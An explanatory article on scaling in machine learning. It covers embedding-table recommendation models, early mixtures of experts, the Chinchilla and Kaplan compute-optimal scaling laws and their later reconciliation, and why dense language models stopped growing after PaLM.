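Persia's 100-trillion-parameter model was purely a test of capacity. Lian and colleagues took a public advertising dataset of 44 million records and added random identifiers until the tables reached that size. At 128 parameters per row, the tables had about 780 billion rows, so each record would have had to look up some 18,000 different rows for every row to be updated even once. The neural network behind the tables had only 12 million parameters. The test showed that 30 machines with 12 TB of memory each could hold the tables, and that training ran about as fast with 100 trillion parameters as with 6 trillion. It did not measure whether the larger model made better recommendations. The model Kwai trained on real data, 3 billion records of seven days of user activity, had 2 trillion parameters in its tables and 34 million elsewhere.

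Recommendation models used little compute per example, but companies used a lot of compute on them overall. *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (Ardalani, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that recommendation took up more than half of all AI training time in data centres. Companies train many such models and keep updating them on new data.

### Do more rows help?

Lian and colleagues wrote that every jump in the size of recommendation models, from Google's 1 billion parameters in 2016 to Meta's 12 trillion, had significantly improved results, and they expected models with 100 trillion soon. Extra rows can help when an embedding table is too small, since different users or items then have to share a row.

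Ardalani and colleagues, at Meta, tested how much further this would go. They trained models that predict clicks, varying the size, the amount of data and the compute over at least three orders of magnitude each, and fitted the error to

L(x) = αx^(−β) + γ

Here x is the quantity being increased, β is how fast the error falls, and γ is the error that would remain however large x became. Ardalani and colleagues enlarged the models in four ways: more rows per table, longer rows, wider layers near the output, and wider layers throughout. At industrial scale, extra parameters hardly reduced the error in any of the four cases. More data still helped, with an exponent of about 0.1, so ten times as much data would close about a fifth of the remaining gap to γ. They concluded that adding parameters to this kind of model was "out of steam".

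This finding concerns models that are already very large, because adding rows was clearly better than lengthening them when a model had few parameters for its data. It also applies only to the design Ardalani and colleagues tested, and they allowed that a better one might change the result.

In *Wukong*, also from Meta, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) sought a better design by enlarging the neural network behind the tables. They argue that larger tables do not help a model learn how its inputs combine, for example that a certain user watches football videos only at weekends. Larger tables also make poor use of new chips, which improve mostly in the speed of arithmetic. The enlarged network stacks layers that each multiply pairs of inputs from the layer before, so one layer can represent combinations of two inputs, two layers combinations of four, and three layers combinations of eight. On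 an internal dataset of 146 billion examples, the predictions kept improving until the model used more than 100 billion operations per example, about 20,000 times as many as Meta's 12-trillion-parameter model.

Later papers mostly conclude that embedding tables are the wrong place to add parameters. In a test described in *UniDot* (2026), doubling the row length brought no gain, doubling the width of the neural network brought a small gain, and running two copies of the network that learned from each other brought a larger one. *Compress, Cross and Scale* (2026) describes a possible reason, called embedding collapse. As rows get longer, the learned values tend to vary along only a few directions, so much of the added space holds little information.

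### Recommendation models since 2024

Meta returned to trillions of parameters with a different design. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that processes a user's history as a language model processes text. Older systems learn from each displayed item as a separate example, with thousands of features such as how often the user has clicked on a topic. The new model takes the items a user saw and what the user did with each, in order, and predicts the next action or item. It can learn from many actions in one pass over the history, whereas the older method would have to process the history again for each action.

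The version that Meta deployed has 1.5 trillion parameters and raised the main measure of user engagement by 12.4 percent in online tests. Zhai and colleagues found that older designs did better with little compute because of their hand-made features, but stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. The new design improved steadily over three orders of magnitude of compute. A year of training the largest version they tested took about as much compute as training GPT-3.

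Most of the 1.5 trillion parameters must still be in tables. The largest tested version had 24 layers with a width of 1,024, and a transformer of that shape has only about 300 million parameters outside its tables, by the 12 × layers × width² rule. The compute comes from running these layers over up to 8,192 actions at a time for a very large number of users.

Other companies now tend to report the size of the neural network on its own:

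- *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025) covers five Google models that make up more than half of the production workload. They have 50 to 300 million weights outside their tables, and their largest tables have 300 million rows.
- *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai, tests dense networks from 0.1 to 8 billion parameters. It also tests a mixture of experts, which had a lower error than the 0.5-billion-parameter dense model it was based on.
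- Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMixer-Large*, report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, serves advertisements with a 7-billion-parameter model and has tested one with 15 billion. The previous design had reached about 1 billion.

ByteDance's counts probably leave out the embedding tables. The system serves hundreds of millions of users, and a row of 64 numbers for each of 300 million users would alone take 19 billion parameters.

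Recommendation models are harder to compare than language models because they combine many different kinds of parts. Landy (2026), in *Data-Efficient Scaling-Law Discovery for Recommendation Systems via Coupled Hyperparameter Scaling*, finds that ranking models benefit from compute roughly according to a power law, but describes a system that fits the relationship separately for each model. Over 34 rounds of changes to Meta's advertising models, the system improved Meta's main measure of prediction error by an average of 0.66 percent.

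### The first mixtures of experts

Like an embedding table, a mixture of experts leaves most of its parameters unused on any one input. The table selects a row by a fixed identifier, while a mixture of experts selects parameters with a learned router.

In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google added a layer of experts to a recurrent language model and enlarged it in steps to 137 billion parameters, when dense language models rarely had more than one billion. Its predictions improved as it grew to 68 billion parameters but got worse at 137 billion, possibly because the model had become too sparse. In 2020, Google's GShard used experts in a 600-billion-parameter transformer that translated 100 languages into English. In January 2021, Switch sent each token to one expert per layer instead of two. Its largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters, with 2,048 experts in each expert layer.

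Several Chinese models soon exceeded a trillion parameters. Alibaba announced M6-T in March 2021, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence followed in June with the 1.75-trillion-parameter Wu Dao 2.0. In October, Alibaba trained M6-10T, which had 10 trillion parameters, on 512 GPUs in ten days. Even if these were the best GPUs Nvidia then sold and ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, the run would have used less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute. BaGuaLu, which Chinese researchers ran on a Sunway supercomputer, reached 174 trillion parameters in 2022. Like Persia's largest run, it was a test of whether the machine could hold and process such a model, and nobody trained the model to completion.

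Epoch AI estimates the training compute of several of these models:

| Model | Design | Total parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6-T | Sparse | about 1 trillion | 5.5 × 10²¹ |
| Switch | Sparse | 1.6 trillion | 8.2 × 10²² |
| GLaM | Sparse | 1.2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | Dense | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | Dense | 280 billion | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Dense | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
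| PaLM | Dense | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Switch had three times as many parameters as PaLM but was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. M6-T was trained with less than 2 percent of the compute used for GPT-3.

The extra parameters were still useful. Google compared a small Switch model of several billion parameters to a dense T5 model of about 220 million that did the same amount of arithmetic per token. Switch reached the same error in about a seventh of the time. It also learned about 2.5 times as fast as a dense model with 740 million parameters, which did 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token. Even the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch did only about a seventh as much arithmetic per token as T5-11B.

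GLaM, which Google announced in December 2021, was the closest match to GPT-3. It had 1.2 trillion parameters, of which about 97 billion were active for each token, and the two models used similar amounts of training compute. GLaM performed better on average across 29 language tasks, with about half as much arithmetic per token.

### Why sparse models did not replace dense ones at first

Despite these results, Google built PaLM as a dense model, and most other developers of large language models stayed with dense designs until 2023. Sparse models had several practical drawbacks.

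Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it still more, and the others learn little. Developers counter this with a penalty for uneven use. They also limit how many tokens an expert may take from each batch, because the experts are on different chips and the busiest one would delay the rest. Tokens over the limit skip the layer, so a poorly balanced model wastes part of its training data as well as its parameters.

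Training could also become unstable. The 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch model trained smoothly, but a 395-billion-parameter version that used about seven times as much compute per token was sometimes unstable. The instability seemed to come from the added compute rather than the number of parameters, which was a bad sign for anyone who wanted to train a sparse model with as much compute as GPT-3.

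Memory was a more lasting problem. Any expert may be used for the next token, so a developer has to keep all of them available. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Switch model takes up 3.2 TB and fills forty 80 GB GPUs, while GPT-3 fits on five. A company with many users can spread the cost of this hardware across them, because their tokens together keep all the experts in use. For a research group or a small service, most of the hardware would be idle most of the time.

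Sparse models were also disappointing after fine-tuning, which was then the usual way to adapt a model to a particular task by training it further on a small dataset. On SQuAD, which tests how well a model answers questions about a passage, the 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch model gave exactly the right answer 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent for the 395-billion-parameter version. With so many parameters, the models easily memorized small datasets.

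Google's ST-MoE, a sparse model with 269 billion parameters, largely solved the problems of stability and fine-tuning in February 2022. One remedy was a penalty that kept the router's internal values small. Google published PaLM less than two months later, so ST-MoE could hardly have affected its design.

### Reading parameter records

Because total parameter count is a poor measure of these models, Epoch AI ranks models by training compute. It calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released, and "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 and GLaM exceed 10²³ FLOP, while Switch falls just short and M6-T is far below it.

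Villalobos and colleagues included some sparse models in their overall trend but left sparse models out when comparing size with compute, because these scale so differently from dense ones. Their fits stop at 2 trillion parameters, so they exclude M6-10T, the capacity tests and Meta's 12-trillion-parameter system.

Including such systems would have changed the result a great deal. From GPT-1 to PaLM, the largest dense language model doubled in size every 3.8 months, or grew about 9 times a year. If the end point is instead BaGuaLu's 174-trillion-parameter test, presented in the same month as PaLM, the doubling time falls to 2.2 months and growth rises to about 41 times a year, although the test produced no usable model. A falling parameter count can also mislead. Meta's 2021 system had 12 trillion parameters and its 2024 system had 1.5 trillion, but by Meta's account the new design was about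 a thousand times more computationally complex than earlier ones.

A growth rate in parameter counts means little unless the models behind it have completed their training and use their parameters in similar ways. Sparse models can be counted by total or active parameters, but a series that switches between the two will show jumps unrelated to compute. Embedding tables are best counted separately, since a company can add a trillion parameters to one by buying more memory.

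## Chinchilla and the revised balance between parameters and data

After 2020, developers of large dense language models added parameters much faster than tokens because they followed the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the compute-optimal split, the combination of parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) estimated it again in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, GPT-3 needed about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as OpenAI used.

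### The 2020 scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, and measured their loss on text not used in training. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that comes next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent. With plenty of data and compute, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by 5 percent.

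"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) compared the learning curves of models of different sizes to find the best size for each amount of compute. A larger model learns more from each token, so it can overtake a smaller one long before either has stopped improving. The paper concluded that developers should train very large models and stop while the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. This approach uses 2.7 times as many parameters but 65 percent less compute than reaching the same loss by training a smaller model to within 2 percent of its eventual level.

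"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the best model size, N parameters, grew with training compute C as N ∝ C^0.73. Since C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, D ∝ C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore have 5.4 times the parameters but train on only 1.9 times the tokens. The paper said, "Big models may be more important than big data."

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also noted that its law had to break down eventually, because the recommended number of tokens grew so slowly that the predicted loss would fall below what a dataset of that size allows. It estimated that this would happen at roughly 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Microsoft and Nvidia used about that much compute to train Megatron-Turing NLG less than two years later.

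### DeepMind's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the models in the OpenAI study had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
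- **Fixed compute.** They set nine compute budgets and spent each on models of many sizes. A model that is too small or too large for its budget has a higher loss, so the results form a valley with the best size at the bottom. This gave C^0.49.
- **A fitted formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs, which gave C^0.46.

With an exponent of 0.5, a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens. The fixed-compute method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for code.

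The fitted formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and from training on a limited number of tokens.

### From the formula to a ratio

The best split for a given amount of compute follows from the formula in four steps.

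1. Fixed compute ties the tokens to the parameters, since D = C/(6N). Substituting this gives L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β, in which only N can vary.
2. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to N is zero: −αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0.
3. Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this point, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more tokens.
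4. Solving for each quantity gives N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

Dividing D by N gives the number of tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters depends on A and B but not on compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are about 1/3, which makes the ratio (B/A)³. B would have to be about 2.7 times A to give 20 tokens per parameter, and a 10 percent error in B/A would change the ratio by about a third.

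The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published do not give 20. With α and β to four decimal places, they give 59 tokens per parameter at Gopher's training compute, while the training-curve method gives 22. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the discrepancy to errors in the fit. They recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

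| Constant | Original fit | New fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program treated the fit as finished. This also explains their implausibly narrow uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published paper made the formula even less accurate.

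The new constants give N ∝ C^0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The replication corrected the formula but supported the main result. However, it uses DeepMind's own runs, so it is not an independent test.

### One budget, two rules

Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The 2020 rule from Kaplan and colleagues is N = 1.3 billion × C^0.73, where N is the number of parameters and C is compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). C is the compute needed when training with very small batches. Training at the batch size Kaplan and colleagues recommended takes twice as much compute, so only half of Gopher's budget, or 3,333 units, goes into the formula. The result is 1.3 billion × 3,333^0.73, or about 485 billion parameters. Dividing the full budget by six times that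 number gives 198 billion training tokens.

With G = 0.1196 and C/6 = 9.6 × 10²², the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a best size of 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126, or about 72 billion parameters. Dividing C/6 by that size gives 1.3 trillion training tokens.

| Split of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.4 |
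| Gopher, as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original formula | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted formula | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.01 for the 2020 split and 1.97 for the best split. The difference is small because most of the loss is a part that no model can remove, but it represents a lot of compute, since a well-balanced model would reach 2.01 with about 30 percent of the budget. This figure is rough because the formula is least reliable for models with so few tokens per parameter. The outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and much higher losses than other runs with similar compute.

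The two rules differ much less at small compute budgets. At 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives 4.68 billion parameters and DeepMind's training curves give 2.86 billion, a factor of 1.6 apart. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss. At Gopher's compute budget, the recommended sizes differ by a factor of seven.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

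For the large-scale test, DeepMind trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but half the width. By the 6ND formula, training it took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. Under the refitted loss formula, only about a fifth of Chinchilla's predicted advantage comes from this extra compute.

| Test | Gopher (%) | Chinchilla (%) |
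|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples in the prompt) | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| BoolQ | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| LAMBADA | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

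Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its average score also beat the 63.4 percent that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. On LAMBADA, it narrowly beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which scored 76.6 percent and has more than seven times as many parameters.

DeepMind changed more than the balance between parameters and tokens. It also used a better optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), kept a more precise copy of the weights, and slightly altered the tokenizer and the data mix. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave less weight to tests of plain text prediction, where this is a particular concern. They had only these two comparable large-scale runs and none at intermediate sizes. Still,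 the gains were broad, and the small test at 10²¹ FLOP supported the same rule.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate was still high when they measured the loss partway through, and the loss was worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have achieved. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Later experiments found that the schedule had little effect on the exponent.

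Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed how much the scaling exponent depends on whether embeddings are counted. By their conversion formula, a model with 20 million parameters has about half of them in its embedding table. When the total grows tenfold, to 200 million, the number outside the table grows about 17-fold. Leaving out embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster than it does. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's fitted loss formula to simulate models in the size range of the 2020 study, counting only the parameters outside the embeddings. They got an exponent of 0.74 with the formula's original constants and 0.78 with refitted ones, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found. When they trained real models of up to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without.

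Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, recreated the OpenAI experiment and corrected it one step at a time, in more than 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. On RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text, the exponent fell from 0.84 to 0.50:

| Setup | Exponent | Best tokens per parameter across the budgets tested |
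|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimizer, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the model's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute estimates, perhaps because it shared its weights with the embedding table. Unlike the embedding lookup, this layer requires a full matrix multiplication, so omitting it understated compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90 percent for the smallest.

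Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Some small models should have finished training before then, so they needed extra tokens to complete the warm-up. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

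The optimizer settings were also poorly suited to small models. With half a million tokens in each batch, a small model got only a few hundred updates at its best training length. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. At Chinchilla's training compute, the resulting rule predicted a best model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's, even though the learning rate never decayed.

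The two explanations are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues originally measured an exponent of 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues explain both. All the problems they identified shrink as models grow, because the last layer becomes a small part of the model and the fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the training run. The 2020 exponent was therefore largely a result of using small models, and developers applied it to models more than a hundred times larger.

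### Does 20 hold for newer models?

Recent studies often find a lower ratio. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for two pools of web text, with no clear change as compute grew and little difference between methods of selecting the text. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports 9.6 for the Adam optimizer on FineWeb, another web dataset. The paper says the ratio is probably lower because each FineWeb token carries more information, so a model of a given size can absorb fewer of them, and because careful tuning lets the model learn from fewer tokens.

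With Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, the ratio was 7.4. This fits the loss formula, because an optimizer that gets more out of each token reduces the B term but not the A term, which shifts the best split towards larger models.

The effect of data quality on this balance is less clear. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of quality to the Chinchilla formula and found that cleaner data allowed much smaller models, but they varied quality by adding noise rather than by choosing better web pages. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that better data favoured larger models at a given compute, based partly on an exponent of 0.58 for model size on one high-quality dataset. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text. Subramanyam and Chen's finding and DeepSeek's could both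 be right, because the first concerns the model size needed to reach a given loss and the second concerns the best use of a fixed compute budget.

Some of the variation comes from measuring data in tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant when the tokenizer changes, while the best number of tokens per parameter does not. If a new tokenizer fits 25 percent more text into each token, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter becomes 16 for the same amount of text.

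It is also uncertain whether the ratio holds at much larger scale. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's stated parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from what a standard formula gives for its models. With either set of counts, the ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter and fell by only about one for each tenfold increase in compute. This result again relies on DeepMind's data. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their own results, which suggested that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models.

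A formula can fit the available runs well and still give a poor estimate of the best ratio. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits the Chinchilla formula separately for two optimizers, with typical errors of only 0.003 to 0.005 in the loss. Its constants for AdamW imply that the best ratio halves with every tenfold increase in compute, while those for Muon imply a fall of about 12 percent. A difference this large is more likely to come from the fits than from the optimizers.

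Such errors are easy to make if all the runs have similar ratios. If every model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal, the parameter and data terms shrink in proportion, and fitting cannot separate their contributions to the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits formulas to runs in which tokens rise in proportion to parameters, then uses them to predict the loss at other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78 percent of the variation, and the formula from the 2020 study explained 50 percent.

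*Skaling* (2026) combines features of the two formulas. On one large set of runs, it cut the Chinchilla formula's error by about two-thirds when predicting the loss of larger models, and by more than half when predicting the loss from longer training. The improvement was small for the most distant predictions. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, also concludes that choices in training and curve fitting can substantially change the results.

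All these ratios assume an unlimited supply of new text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated or paraphrased text improves a model less than new text does, and that how much less depends on the model's size and how much text it has already trained on. The usual split between parameters and data is then no longer the best in most practical cases, though this result comes from models with at most 600 million parameters.

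The difference between 10 and 20 tokens per parameter matters little when choosing a model size. By the refitted formula, a model whose ratio is off by a factor of two needs only about 4 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A model with half or twice the best number of parameters, and so about four times or a quarter of the best ratio, needs only about 18 percent more. Developers could therefore make their models considerably smaller than the compute-optimal size, which reduces the compute needed to run them, with little extra training compute.

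## Why dense models stopped growing after 2022

After April 2022, PaLM's 540 billion parameters remained close to the ceiling for dense language models, even though developers spent far more compute on training. Two published dense models exceed it, but neither is a fully trained successor. Google's 562-billion-parameter model for controlling robots, the subject of *PaLM-E* (2023), is PaLM itself joined to a vision model of 22 billion parameters, as *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) explains. Tele-FLM-1T had only a brief run at its full size. The other large dense models with published sizes are all smaller than PaLM:

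| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 340 billion | 9 trillion |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 123 billion | – |
| March 2025 | Command A | Cohere | 111 billion | – |
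| April 2025 | Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion |

Nvidia also released a dense model with 253 billion parameters in April 2025, but made it by cutting down Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* collects the designs of selected open models. Its largest dense model from 2026 has 33 billion parameters, and all its larger models from that year are mixtures of experts. The gallery doesn't cover every model, so a larger dense one may exist.

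### Early explanations

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that the race to build larger models was over. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, quotes his prediction that "we'll make them better in other ways". He argued that capability matters rather than parameter count, so a smaller model, or several working together, would do just as well. VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending* adds that he compared the interest in parameter counts to chipmakers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s, but said the counts might still rise.

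VentureBeat suspected that dense models stopped growing because of the cost of GPUs. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, thought developers had found out that they "may have made models larger than necessary".

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, attributes the halt in model growth partly to the cost of running models. Until early 2023, developers chose the model size that gave the most capability for their training compute. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then attracted far more users than developers had planned for, and running the models became a large part of their costs. Erdil also cites the Chinchilla scaling law, models that reason at length before answering, and training data written by other models.

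### The Chinchilla correction works only once

Under DeepMind's rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. The best size for a compute budget of C FLOP is therefore the square root of C/120. For PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives 144 billion parameters, just over a quarter of PaLM's actual size. A developer who adopted the rule in 2022 could build a much smaller model with the same compute and expect it to be better.

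After that, the same rule implies that dense models should grow. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, the compute-optimal size of a dense model would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year. A 540-billion-parameter model becomes compute-optimal at 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 14 times PaLM's compute, and fivefold annual growth would produce that increase in less than two years.

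Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 20-to-1 rule gives 563 billion parameters for this budget, but Meta fitted its own scaling law to test runs of at most 10²² FLOP, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Extrapolating from these runs by a factor of 3,800 gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Such a long extrapolation is sensitive to rounding, and the rounded constants Meta published give about 600 billion parameters and 10.5 trillion tokens. Meta also found that the loss depends less on the exact model size as the budget grows, so it had some freedom in choosing the size.

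The revised scaling laws are nearly enough to explain why PaLM remained the largest dense model through mid-2024, but they don't explain why dense models didn't grow after that. Two more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by 25 and the optimal size of a dense model by about five, to around 2 trillion parameters by July 2026. No developer has published a fully trained dense model near that size.

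### Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B

Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023 and Llama 3 70B in April 2024. Both have 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens (1.8 trillion according to a later Meta paper) and the second on about 15 trillion. Training compute rose about 7.5-fold, from 8.4 × 10²³ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 20 training tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal size is 84 billion parameters for Llama 2 70B's training budget and 229 billion for Llama 3 70B's. Llama 2 70B was already close to that size, but Llama 3 70B was less than a third of it. The Chinchilla correction can't explain why Llama 3 70B was so small for its budget. Sparse designs and long reasoning can't explain it either, because both models are dense and neither reasons at length before answering.

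At the Llama 3 launch, Meta said that a larger model could have matched its smaller models' results with less training compute, but that smaller ones are "much more efficient during inference", that is, when people use them (as quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 3*). Meta kept its flagship, Llama 3.1 405B, near the compute-optimal size and overtrained the models it expected people to run most.

The comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3 is clearer evidence about model size than about the effect of more data, because the tokenizer and data filtering also changed. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 English characters per token, up from 3.17, so 7.5 times as many tokens contain about nine times as much text. Meta also filtered the text more carefully, partly with classifiers trained on labels from Llama 2.

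### When a smaller model is cheaper overall

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how much overtraining makes sense. Using a model takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token. If users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT

Sardana and colleagues look for the N and D that minimise this total while keeping the loss at a chosen value. They assume that the developer can predict T before training, and that people would use two equally good models equally often. The problem has no neat algebraic solution, so they find the best size numerically.

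As an example, take a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like Chinchilla. In the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, its limited size adds 0.081 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.075. Halving the size raises the first term to 0.104. To reach the same loss, the smaller model has to bring the second term down to 0.053, which takes 3.6 trillion tokens. A 20-billion-parameter model needs 16.2 trillion. The table gives compute in units of 10²³ FLOP:

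| Parameters | Training tokens | Training only | With 1 trillion tokens of use | With 10 trillion | With 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 145.9 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 77.7 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 59.5 |

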